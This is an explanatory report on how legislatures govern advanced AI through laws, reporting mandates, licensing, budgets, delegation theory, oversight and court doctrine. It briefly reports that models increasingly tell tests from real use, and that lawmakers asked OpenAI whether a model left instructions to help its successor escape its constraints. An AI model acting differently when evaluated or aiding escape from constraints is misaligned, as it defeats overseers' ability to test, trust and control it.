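# How legislatures can govern advanced AI: laws, reporting mandates, budgets and oversight

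## What a legislature can do about advanced AI

A legislature can govern artificial intelligence through its powers to make laws, approve public spending and supervise the executive, the part of government that carries out the laws. Lawmakers can order an AI company to test its products or publish facts about them. They can fund or underfund an office that checks the company's work, and they can call in officials and chief executives for questioning. The European Union, South Korea and several US states have passed laws that cover the most capable AI models. The US Congress has passed narrower ones, mostly about research and the government's own use of AI.

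### Frontier models and ordinary software

Most of the recent laws and bills use the concept of a frontier model. *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research office, describes frontier models as the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers train them on very large datasets, and people use them for many different jobs. The best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini.

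Programmers write ordinary software instruction by instruction, so if a payroll program pays someone twice, an engineer can look for the line that did it. Engineers cannot trace a frontier model's errors this way, because its behavior comes from training. Its developer builds a network of simple connected units, feeds it huge amounts of text and other data, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the strength of the connections (the "weights") when the network makes mistakes. The result is a vast set of numbers that nobody fully understands. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries, this makes risk hard to manage because new abilities sometimes appear unpredictably and tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world (the "evaluation gap"). The report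 adds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A law that simply banned the release of unsafe models would therefore require developers to prove that their models are safe, which they do not know how to do.

Developers also know far more about their models than anyone outside does, and they have commercial reasons to keep it that way. Once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall the model, which is the standard remedy for a faulty product. However, building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the number of developers small and makes the legislature's job easier.

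Opponents of new AI laws argue that agencies can apply existing ones, that good rules for such a fast-moving technology are hard to write, and that new rules burden small firms most, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. The dilemma is less severe for reporting requirements, because a legislature can require developers to hand over information before it knows what else to require of them.

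A law also has to specify which models it covers. Many frontier laws and bills use a compute threshold, which is the number of training operations above which a legal duty applies. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, call such thresholds arbitrary because they measure computing power rather than risk. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, define frontier AI by its capabilities and set no threshold. That definition works for a research report, but a company needs to know whether a law applies to it, preferably before it starts training, and it can estimate its computation in advance but not its model's abilities. Still, the objection to compute thresholds has merit and is getting stronger. Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains have come increasingly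 from refinement after the main training run and from extra computation while the model is in use, and a threshold that counts only the main run misses both.

### Tools aimed at companies

The most direct tool is a statutory duty, something the law itself obliges a company to do. Illinois has enacted one that, according to Beier and MacCarthy, requires a yearly outside audit of large AI models.

A legislature can also use liability law, which gives people who suffer harm a right to sue and lets companies decide how to avoid lawsuits. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate has passed, would create a federal civil remedy for victims of sexually explicit deepfakes, according to JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026*. This approach suits harms with an identifiable victim and a defendant who can pay, but a catastrophe might involve neither.

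Reporting mandates require companies to publish information or send it to the government, but do not prohibit any activity. California's A.B. 2013, a 2024 law, requires developers of generative AI to disclose which data they train on. Newer laws require frontier developers to write a safety framework, which describes how they assess and limit severe risks, and to report the critical safety incidents that each law lists.

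Licensing, the strictest of these tools, bars a developer from releasing a model, or in some versions training it, without prior government approval. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing regime for sophisticated AI, which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, lists among the proposals before the Senate Judiciary Committee. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, asks companies to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before they share it with other trusted partners. Because companies may decline, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the order short of formal licensing. Some bills would instead license independent verification organisations, private bodies that check a developer's safety practices. A House discussion draft of June 2026, the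 Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, issue these licences. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced a month later, would make large developers undergo such a check every six months, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

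### Tools aimed at officials and other legislatures

A legislature can give orders to agencies as well as to companies. The Advancing American AI Act requires every federal agency except the Defense Department to keep an inventory of its current and planned uses of AI. Congress can also create a new agency by law, or establish an existing office in law so that a later administration cannot undo its legal status on its own. Committees in both chambers have advanced bills to do this for the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, or a similar body.

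Delegation is a law's grant of power to an agency to make rules or decisions. Garvey and Stiff (2023) explain in *Congress’s Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies* that an agency generally has only the authority Congress delegates to it, and that the more precisely Congress writes the grant, the less discretion the agency has. Congress can put an expiry date on the grant. It can also add a "report and wait" clause, which requires the agency to tell Congress what it plans to do and then wait for a fixed period, so that lawmakers have time to object or pass a law against the plan.

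In June 2026, Congress had passed no frontier AI law, but the executive already had broad discretion to restrict AI models through export controls, a power Congress had granted years earlier. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used this power to make Anthropic restrict access to two leading models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, and they were unavailable for more than two weeks. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Beier and MacCarthy want Congress to hold this power to the same standards as any new AI statute. Otherwise, they argue, the executive will bypass the statute.

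An appropriation lets an agency spend a stated sum for a stated purpose. Congress can start or stop a programme by granting or refusing one. It can also attach a rider, a clause in a spending law that forbids a use of the money or sets conditions on it. Congress has used riders to limit the enforcement of federal marijuana laws and the transfer of detainees from Guantánamo Bay, and it could use one to bar the Commerce Department from spending anything on a particular AI rule. A lack of dedicated funding can also limit a programme. Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to help form a clearinghouse for information on AI-related security flaws, but the order relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

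Lawmakers can also question AI companies directly. In August 2026 House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions with a deadline, including one about whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that they also wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, which only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could arrange. In September senators of both parties sent OpenAI separate questions about a breach at the AI startup Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Such letters have no legal force, but a single committee can issue a subpoena, which obliges the recipient to hand over documents or testify. Committees differ in who controls subpoenas. The chair of the Senate's homeland security committee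 can issue them without the consent of the committee's senior minority member, according to the Future of Life Institute, and in May 2026 the chair of the commerce committee was seeking the same power.

The Senate also votes on the president's nominees for senior posts, including the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. Senators can therefore ask a nominee in public when he or she would apply those controls to an AI model.

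Congress can use preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, to limit how state legislatures govern AI. By late April 2025, lawmakers in at least 48 US states had introduced more than 1,000 bills that year that mentioned AI. The House draft of June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Preemption reduces developers' legal duties if Congress puts nothing in place of the state duties it removes, but increases them if the federal replacements are stronger.

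### Presidents, prime ministers and the European Commission

These tools are easier to use in some countries than in others. In the United States a bill needs majorities in both the House and the Senate and then the president's signature, or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Voters elect the president separately, and Congress cannot dismiss a president over a policy disagreement. Congress is therefore independent of the president but finds it very hard to pass laws. Since 2017 its members have introduced hundreds of bills that mention artificial intelligence, but by May 2025 it had enacted fewer than 30, nearly half of them as provisions inside spending or defence authorisation laws. Much of the work of governing AI therefore happens in budgets, in committees and in the states.

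The United Kingdom has nearly the opposite problem, because bills nearly always pass or fail as ministers wish. The party or coalition that commands the House of Commons forms the government, ministers sit in Parliament, and the government controls most of the Commons timetable. Ministers can also do a good deal without legislation, such as setting up what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. British committees question ministers and companies, but most of their members belong to the governing party, and Parliament does not confirm ministers in office.

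In the European Union, with few exceptions, only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then amend the proposal and must agree on one text. Their amendments can be substantial. For example, the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, and one was added during negotiations with Parliament and the Council. The Act also lets the Commission change the compute threshold, but either Parliament or the Council can block a change. A single house of Congress can't block a US agency's decision this way, because the Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in 1983.

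### Four tests of whether a measure works

There are four questions to ask about a measure: did the legislature enact it, did the responsible agency carry it out (by writing the rules, hiring the staff and opening the office that receives the reports), did those under the duty comply, and did developers or officials then act differently from how they would have otherwise? For a hearing or a subpoena, enactment means that the committee held or issued it. When the duty falls on an agency, carrying out the measure and complying with it are the same thing.

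A legal duty does little if nobody can check whether companies are meeting it. In 2021 New York City's council passed Local Law 144, which requires employers that use automated tools to help choose job candidates to publish the results of a yearly bias audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Some of the others may not use a tool that the law covers. But the law largely lets employers decide whether it applies to them, so an outsider can't tell which companies are exempt and which are breaking the law.

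The fourth test is harder, because companies also act on their own. Twelve published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues note that most such risk management was voluntary at the time. If a law then requires frameworks, those companies may already comply fully, and the law may change little except to make it harder for them to drop the practice later.

Few kinds of evidence bear on more than one or two of these questions.

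| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Why lawmakers or agencies might act in a certain way | How often they do |
| Court rulings | What a legislature may lawfully do | Whether doing it would help |
| Statute texts | Who must do what, and the penalty for failing | Whether anyone obeys |
| Measured effects in other industries | Whether a tool changed behaviour there | Whether AI developers would respond alike |
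| Compliance studies | How many companies published what the law demands | Whether the contents are true |
| Enforcement cases | That a regulator is able and willing to act | How many breaches it missed |
| Audits of agencies | Which orders an agency met, and how late | Whether the orders were worth giving |
| Budget records | What lawmakers granted and agencies spent | What the money achieved |
| Oversight cases | How pressure on one official or company played out | How the average hearing turns out, since people write up the dramatic ones |
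| Legislative records | Which bills passed and which died | Why, unless other evidence helps |

Data on harm would help with the fourth test, but few countries collect it systematically. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Where reporting is that patchy, a new law may well increase the number of recorded incidents even as developers become more careful.

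## What theory predicts about delegation and oversight

Legislators who want to govern AI depend on people who know more about it than they do, directly on the officials who carry out the law and indirectly on the companies that build the models. Political scientists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (the legislature) delegates a task to an agent (an agency) that has more expertise or time, then has trouble telling whether the agent did it well. The sociologist Max Weber thought the experts would always prevail, because bureaucracies guard what they know. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) argued in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* that delegation amounts to giving power away only when the agency knows so much more than lawmakers that they cannot tell its helpful actions from its harmful ones. The legislature can still legally punish the agency in that case, but doesn't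 know when to do so.

### A fixed rule or a free hand

*Delegating Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) treats delegation as a choice between the disadvantages of writing policy into law and those of leaving it to an agency. A simplified version of the model needs only a little arithmetic.

Suppose a law has to set a compute threshold, and a number line measures how lenient the rule is in practice. The legislature wants 0, where positive numbers are too lenient and negative numbers are too strict. The outcome is the policy on paper plus a shock that nobody could foresee when the law passed. For example, a new training method might give models below the threshold dangerous abilities, making the rule more lenient than it looked. The shock is equally likely to fall anywhere between -R and R, and only the agency sees it before acting. The legislature's loss is the square of the distance from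 0, so missing by 2 is four times as bad as missing by 1.

If lawmakers fix the rule in the statute, the best they can do is aim at 0. The outcome then equals the shock, and the legislature's average loss is the average squared shock, R²/3. If they delegate, the agency sees the shock, cancels it and gets the outcome it wants, a, so the legislature's loss is always a². Delegation is therefore better for the legislature when a² is below R²/3, which means the agency's goal is within about 0.58R of the legislature's.

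If R = 3, a fixed rule gives the legislature an average loss of 3. Delegating to an agency that wants 1 gives it a loss of only 1, so lawmakers delegate. If a newly elected president then appoints an agency head who wants 2, the loss from delegation rises to 4, and the legislature would prefer the fixed rule.

A law can also delegate within limits, for example by letting the agency choose any policy between -2 and 2. The agency head who wants an outcome of 2 and sees a shock of -1 would like to set the policy at 3 but has to stop at 2, so the outcome is 1. Averaged over the shocks, the limits slightly reduce the loss from delegation before the election and greatly reduce it afterward.

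| Average cost to the legislature when R = 3 | Agency wants 1 | Agency wants 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule fixed in the statute | 3 | 3 |
| Agency free to choose any policy | 1 | 4 |
| Agency free to choose between -2 and 2 | 0.78 | 2.5 |

The limits matter because a legislature can't easily take a power back. It has to pass a new law, which the president who chose the agency head can veto. McCubbins points out in *Abdication or Delegation?* that an agency can therefore keep its policy by pleasing a single chamber of Congress, or the president alone. Lawmakers can allow for the coming election when they decide whether to delegate. If they give the second agency head a probability q, their expected loss from unlimited delegation after the election is 1 + 3q, which stays below 3 until q passes two thirds. So in this example, a legislature should delegate even if it thinks the second agency head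 is somewhat more likely than not.

The assumption that the agency sees the shock is the weak point for AI. A real agency has to estimate the shock with the staff and access it has. If the mean square of its remaining error is s², the legislature's expected loss from delegating is a² + s². With R = 3 and a = 1, delegation beats a fixed rule only if s² is below 2, so the agency must remove more than a third of the lawmakers' uncertainty. An office with no model testers and no access to the models removes none of it, and the expected loss from delegating is 4, even though the office broadly shares the legislature's aims. Developers hold most of the information about frontier models, so giving an AI agency power probably achieves little unless the legislature also funds staff and requires companies to report.

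In *Rule versus Discretion*, Montagnes and Wolton add a drawback of discretion that the simple model leaves out. Companies invest less when they can't predict what a regulator will ask of them, and under some conditions this makes a rigid rule better than discretion even when the agency is unbiased. A developer deciding whether to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run would want to know the rules first. The more the legislature wants the training run to happen, the more reason it has to settle them in advance.

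### When lawmakers write the detail themselves

The model implies that legislatures should write detailed laws when they distrust whoever will carry them out. Hall and Miler (2008) credit this point to several studies, including the 2002 book *Deliberate Discretion?* by the political scientists John Huber and Charles Shipan. The book argues that lawmakers also need the time and staff to write detailed laws and enough votes to pass them. They have less reason to write such laws if courts or some other body will correct the agency for them. Huber and Shipan tested the argument by counting words in US states' laws on Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and in the labour laws of parliamentary democracies. Word counts are a crude measure, since a long law can grant powers as well as limit them, but they allow comparison across many legislatures.

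By this reasoning, we should expect a British government with a secure majority to pass short AI laws that leave a lot to ministers, because the people writing the bill will also run the programme. We should expect more detailed laws from the European Parliament and the Council, which don't control the Commission. A part-time US state legislature might distrust its governor's agencies but lack the staff to write anything precise about frontier models.

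Later elections complicate this, because lawmakers worry about their successors as well as about the agency. In an earlier model, Epstein and O'Halloran (1994) found that a Congress with good information and the power to revisit an agency's decisions delegates a good deal even to agencies it disagrees with, and more as the future gets harder to predict. But when lawmakers expect the majority's views to change, the same model yields either agencies with little authority, tightly constrained by their founding law, or agencies with very broad powers. *Strategic Delegation?*, an experiment with US state legislators, examines the related claim that uncertain elections make lawmakers want to shield agencies from politics. Scholars disagree about how to measure both the uncertainty and the shielding, so this part of the theory is less certain than the rest.

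Legislators can also leave the details to judges by creating a right to sue. In Stephenson's comparison, agencies tend to be consistent across issues but change over time, while courts vary across issues but stay fairly stable over time. A legislature that fears the next president more than uneven rulings should therefore lean towards liability.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

After lawmakers delegate to an agency, they need a way to find out what it is doing. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz 1984) distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, members of Congress look for problems themselves, for instance by having staff read an agency's model test reports every quarter. In "fire alarm" oversight, they wait until somebody complains. McCubbins and Schwartz think that politicians will usually prefer fire alarms, which save time, raise problems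 that voters care about, and let a member take credit for fixing them, whereas a patrol may turn up a failing that interests nobody. If McCubbins and Schwartz are right, a committee that holds few hearings may still have its agency well under control, because officials know that complaints will reach Congress.

For that to work, someone has to see the harm, have a recognised right to be heard (or at least a place to take the complaint), and reach a legislator who will act. Hall and Miler stress the last step, which theorists often take for granted, because an alarm changes nothing unless a legislator decides to intervene. The first step can also fail. A rejected job applicant often has no idea that software screened the application. Even a researcher who goes looking can't always tell who is breaking a rule, as happened with New York City's hiring law.

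Much of American AI law is state law, which creates an extra difficulty for oversight. Seifter (2018) found that state agencies are generally less transparent than federal ones, and that watchdog groups and a shrinking local press follow them less closely. A handful of national groups may well watch California's frontier AI rules closely, but there is less reason to expect them to watch an agency in a smaller state as closely.

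Fire-alarm oversight is poorly suited to the worst AI risks. A model that could help someone build a weapon may not have hurt anyone yet, and the people best placed to notice the danger work for its developer. Legislators can try to create an alarm by protecting employees who come forward or by requiring companies to report critical safety incidents. But if the first clear sign of trouble would be the disaster itself, patrols are the better choice under the theory, even though they are expensive.

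Legislators must also decide whether to believe an alarm. Bawn (1994) notes in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that the people who raise alarms by definition have something at stake. Lupia and McCubbins worked out when legislators can learn from them anyway. It helps if the complainant has roughly the same goals as the legislator, if someone else might check the claim, if lying carries a penalty, or if the legislator can see someone take an action that requires a sacrifice. Without any of these conditions, legislators learn nothing from the complaint.

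The expected penalty for a lie is the fine times the chance of being caught. If a company faces a $10 million fine for a false safety report and a 20% chance of exposure, lying costs it $2 million on average. Legislators who receive its report can conclude that either the report is true or the company had more than $2 million to gain by lying. This inference is useful when little money is at stake, but close to useless for a model that will earn billions, unless the fine or the chance of exposure is much larger.

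Bawn objects mainly that the groups that win or lose from regulation don't share Congress's aims. They usually want more extreme policies than either Congress or the agency, and Congress knows it. Legislators can guess what an AI company or a safety campaign would like, but they don't know what the current rules achieve. They therefore have to rely mostly on checking what these groups tell them and penalizing false claims. Lupia and McCubbins suggest setting rivals against each other, since each has a reason to expose the other's false claims. This should work where both sides can examine the evidence, but a safety group with no access to a model's internal test results can't contradict the company that ran the tests.

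Other critics doubt that legislators have enough reason to respond at all. Everyone benefits when a committee keeps an agency honest, but only some members do the work, so each would rather leave it to someone else. There is evidence of more oversight than these critics would expect. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) report that committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies, and Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that Congress oversees the executive more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. But a count of oversight activity doesn't show whether it did any good. Menashi, in *Congressional Incentives and the Administrative State*, argues that members have incentives to favor oversight over legislating. A Congress that questions AI companies every month but passes no frontier AI law would be an example.

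Oversight can also do harm. *Over-Accountability* (Stephenson and Gersen, 2014) describes cases in which a rational but poorly informed overseer rewards bad decisions and punishes good ones. Suppose a committee hears about every harm from a model that an official let through, but never about the benefits lost when the official blocks a harmless one. An official who wants to avoid criticism will block too many models. If the committee mostly hears from companies complaining about delay, the same official will let too many through. More hearings would make either problem worse unless the committee also got better information.

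### Procedures as a means of control

Legislators can avoid some of this by shaping how an agency decides. In a 1987 article, *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*, Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that elected officials choose procedures to steer an agency's later decisions, even though the procedures look like neutral guarantees of fairness. They still held this view in *The Political Economy of Law* (2007), published under their joint name, McNollgast.

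The main American example is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires an agency to announce that it is considering a new rule, invite comments, address the evidence it receives and give reasons for its decision. An agency therefore can't surprise Congress with a finished policy that already has organized support. Lawmakers learn from the comments who objects and how strongly, and the delay gives them time to step in. They can benefit from this process without understanding the technical question. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, makes a similar point about judges, who can check whether an agency gave its real reasons and considered the evidence even when they can't judge whether its answer was right.

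Procedures also help some groups more than others, which McCubbins calls stacking the deck. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission originally had to let outside bodies write its safety rules, and it couldn't afford to cover their costs. Only groups willing to pay came forward, mainly consumer organisations and manufacturer-sponsored testing bodies, so the regulated businesses gained considerable power over the rules. Congress would run a similar risk if independent verification organisations relied mainly on the developers they check for their income.

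The burden of proof may be the most important procedural choice for AI, because whoever bears it usually fails when the facts are very uncertain. American law requires a drug company to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. For chemicals, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 instead required the Environmental Protection Agency to prove a substance hazardous before regulating it. McCubbins, writing in the late 1990s, reported that few new drugs reached the American market compared with other countries, while the agency had been unable to regulate any of some 50,000 chemicals, apart from those that posed an imminent risk. Drugs and chemicals differ in many other ways, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment, but the gap is large.

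If a licensing law required real proof that a frontier model is safe, it could block nearly every release. An agency that had to prove danger before acting might block almost none. Lawmakers who want something in between have to specify what evidence is enough, such as passing scores on a set list of tests, and accept that the tests will miss some risks.

McCubbins also credits procedural rules with halting nuclear construction. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 made agencies study the environmental effects of their projects and made it easier for campaigners to sue, and nobody ordered a new American nuclear plant between 1978 and 1985. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because rising costs, weak demand for electricity and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also discouraged new plants.

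At least two direct tests have gone against the theory. In *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, Balla studied the comments on a reform of Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. Congress meant the reform to benefit certain groups of doctors, yet the agency responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall. Woods surveyed state administrators and found that where agencies had to analyse the costs, risks or economic effects of their rules, administrators saw elected politicians as having less influence over them. Woods's survey measured perceptions, and Balla allows that Congress may have influenced Medicare in other ways. Still, these results make it unsafe to assume that a comment period will favour the groups the legislature meant to help. An AI agency that asks for technical comments may hear mostly from developers, because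 they have the data and lawyers to prepare them.

Wiseman and Wright (2018) object that the theory neglects the courts, whose doctrines determine how closely judges examine an agency's reasons and how much they defer to its reading of a vague law. McCubbins does include judges, who enforce procedures so that Congress doesn't have to. But the terms of delegation change when the doctrine changes, as in 2024, when the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of the statutes they administer.

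### Laws that have to keep up

Procedures slow agencies down, and legislation is even slower. McNollgast's *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (1999) describes the 1946 Act as the start of a body of law that biases policy towards the status quo. This is a serious drawback when the existing rule is a compute threshold that developers' progress is making obsolete.

The delegation model can show how much a legislature loses when a statute becomes outdated. Suppose that better training methods make a fixed threshold more lenient each year, until the average outcome is 2 instead of 0. The legislature's loss under the fixed rule is now 2² + 3, or 7. If an agency adjusts the threshold, the loss is 1 if the agency wants 1, and 4 if it wants 2. In a field that moves this fast, even the agency that the legislature came to distrust after the election does better than an outdated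 statute. In Callander and Krehbiel's model, which combines delegation with supermajority rules and follows policy over time, a legislature gains more from letting someone else adjust a law when amending it takes more votes.

A sunset clause, under which a law or an agency's authority expires on a set date, forces the legislature to reconsider it. The agency's supporters must then pass a law to keep it going, whereas normally its critics must pass one to stop it. The leverage this gives lawmakers depends on what happens if nothing passes. Suppose having no rule would be 3 units too lenient on average, for a loss of 3² + 3, or 12. Lawmakers would then renew even the agency that gives them a loss of 4, and everyone would know it. If the law instead named an up-to-date fallback rule with a loss of 3, they could credibly refuse to renew. A sunset also suits companies that want no law, since they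 need only one chamber or the president to block renewal.

Periodic review is milder because nothing changes unless the legislature acts. The law requires someone to report every year or two on whether the rules still make sense. An agency that reviews itself may be slow to reveal its own failures, the drawback Lupia and McCubbins see in all such self-reporting. A review by an outside body with access to the agency's files should be more useful.

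The third option is to let the agency update the threshold, subject to a veto by Parliament or the Council, as the EU's AI Act does. Upper and lower limits would work here as they did in the first example, though lawmakers would have to move them from time to time. Lupia and McCubbins show that when proposing a change takes an agency a lot of effort, legislators can infer that the change it wants is large. But a demanding procedure also discourages the small, frequent corrections that a compute threshold needs. A simple procedure for changes within the limits and a more demanding one for changes beyond them would avoid most of the conflict between these two aims. Caputo would let AI systems propose risk thresholds under clear guidance and set procedures, though an accountable human might still have to accept or reject them.

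### A prediction for each tool

These theories are useful here only if evidence could count against them. The predictions below apply them to the tools legislatures have for governing AI.

| Tool | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory duties | Lawmakers write more detail when their rivals control the executive | Laws are just as vague under divided government |
| Liability | Court-made standards survive elections better than agency rules, but vary more between kinds of harm | Court standards shift with each new president |
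| Mandated reporting | Companies comply more when outsiders can tell whom the law covers and can check the reports | Compliance is as high where nobody can check |
| Licensing | Where developers must prove safety, releases stall; where the agency must prove danger, it rarely acts | Releases stay quick, or restrictions common, despite a heavy burden of proof |
| Independent verification | Verifiers that depend on developers for income are more lenient | They report as many faults as publicly funded ones |
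| Delegation | Agency rules change direction after elections unless the law sets limits | Rules stay steady under broad grants of power |
| Appropriations | Agencies with new AI duties but no new staff miss deadlines or rely on companies' own claims | Unfunded agencies do as well as funded ones |
| Riders | Agencies obey spending bans more reliably than orders to act, because a forbidden payment leaves a record | Agencies ignore bans as often as orders |
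| Hearings and subpoenas | Committees act after incidents and complaints, and get results when they can impose a cost | Routine hearings with no threat behind them change as much |
| Confirmation votes | Nominees make firmer commitments on AI when the Senate could plausibly reject them | Commitments are as firm when approval is certain |
| Preemption | Federal AI rules attract more watchdogs and press than the state rules they replace | Scrutiny falls after the states lose their role |
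| Sunset clauses | Lawmakers renew powers they dislike unless the law names an acceptable fallback | They let such powers lapse with nothing to replace them |

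## What courts allow legislatures to require, delegate and investigate

Some controls that work well in delegation theory are unlawful in the United States. Congress can't let one chamber cancel an agency's decision, and since June 2026 it probably can't stop a president from dismissing the heads of a regulator. It can still give an agency power within limits and make companies report facts about their products. Courts have decided few cases about AI laws, so most relevant rulings concern other subjects, including deportation, tariffs and pork sales.

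### Giving power to an agency

An AI statute can't let the Senate or a committee cancel an agency's new compute threshold. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a similar veto in the immigration statute, which let either chamber of Congress reverse a decision to let someone stay in the country. The House had used it against Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa but was allowed to remain by an immigration judge. The Court reasoned that the House's vote changed Chadha's legal rights and was therefore legislation, which must pass both chambers and go to the president for signature or veto. An AI statute can still include a "report and wait" clause, which delays a new threshold so that Congress has time to pass a law blocking it. If the president supports the threshold, its opponents will need enough votes to override a veto.

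The U.S. Supreme Court lets Congress delegate broad power to an agency as long as it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Court has struck down statutes for delegating too much only twice, both times in 1935, according to *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*. In the case the comment discusses, six justices upheld the Federal Communications Commission's power to set the contributions that telecoms companies make to a fund for phone and internet access. The Court's decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* requires Congress to make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority. An AI law could probably meet this test by telling an agency to prevent models from helping people build biological weapons, for example, and listing what the agency may require of developers.

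The ruling also matters for independent verification organisations. The justices let a private company help the commission run the fund because the commission kept all decision-making authority and used the company only for non-binding advice, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*. A law that lets CAISI overrule a private verifier therefore looks legally safer than one that makes the verifier's decision final.

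Courts are sceptical when an agency claims a large new power under old or vague wording. The Environmental Protection Agency read its authority to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants as permission to shift electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court rejected this reading in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress.

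In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court also rejected President Trump's emergency tariffs in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. He had imposed them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency. Six justices held that this wording doesn't include a power to tax. The Act lists many specific powers but not tariffs, and no earlier president had used it to impose them in almost 50 years. Only three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine, and they saw no exception to it for emergencies or foreign affairs. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. A president who stretched an old statute to license AI models could therefore lose the votes of both groups.

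The emergency Act would be an awkward basis for licensing anyway, because it applies only to threats that come mainly from abroad and covers only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Export controls, such as those the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic in June 2026, are less exposed to this ruling because Congress has expressly authorised them.

For 40 years, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, until the Supreme Court told them in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* to use their own judgment, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains. But Congress can still deliberately give an agency discretion. Judges then check that the agency stays within the limits of that discretion and acts reasonably, according to CAELP's *Administrative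 Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). If a law covers "advanced AI models" without defining the term, a judge will decide what "advanced" means. If the law instead lets the agency define the term by choosing a compute threshold between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, the judge mostly checks that the number is in that range and that the agency gave good reasons for it.

A licensing regime therefore needs clear authorization from Congress. The executive order of June 2026 could not lawfully have made its review of new models mandatory, because it invoked no statute. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) predicts that courts would have blocked an attempt to do so at once. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also conclude that licensing would take a new statute. The statute would have to specify which models need approval, whether the rule applies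 to training, release or both, what a developer has to show, and how far the agency can change these terms. Mark and Scher worry that even then, rulemaking procedures may be too slow for AI.

### Who controls the regulator

Congress used to shield some regulators by letting the president dismiss their members only for reasons such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down this protection for the Federal Trade Commission and overruled the 1935 precedent that had allowed it. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. Executive power includes writing binding rules for companies, deciding cases against them within the agency, and suing them in federal court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump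 v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A commission that licensed AI models would almost certainly do at least one of these. The dissenters replied that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that independent agencies date back to 1887. On the same day, the Court preserved the protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's distinct history, which a new AI agency would lack.

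As in the delegation model, an AI agency's aims will therefore probably change with the president, which makes limits in the statute more valuable. The Congressional Research Service lists other options. Congress could require a quorum, which would let the Senate stop an agency from acting by refusing to confirm new members. Or it could require more than a simple majority of commissioners for decisions, so that someone from the minority party has to agree.

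Both options could leave the agency unable to act. If developers may release models unless the commission objects, it could not stop them while it lacks a quorum, whereas under a licensing rule it could not approve any new release. A president can also dismiss the minority party's commissioners and leave their seats empty, so a supermajority rule would have to count vacant seats as well as filled ones.

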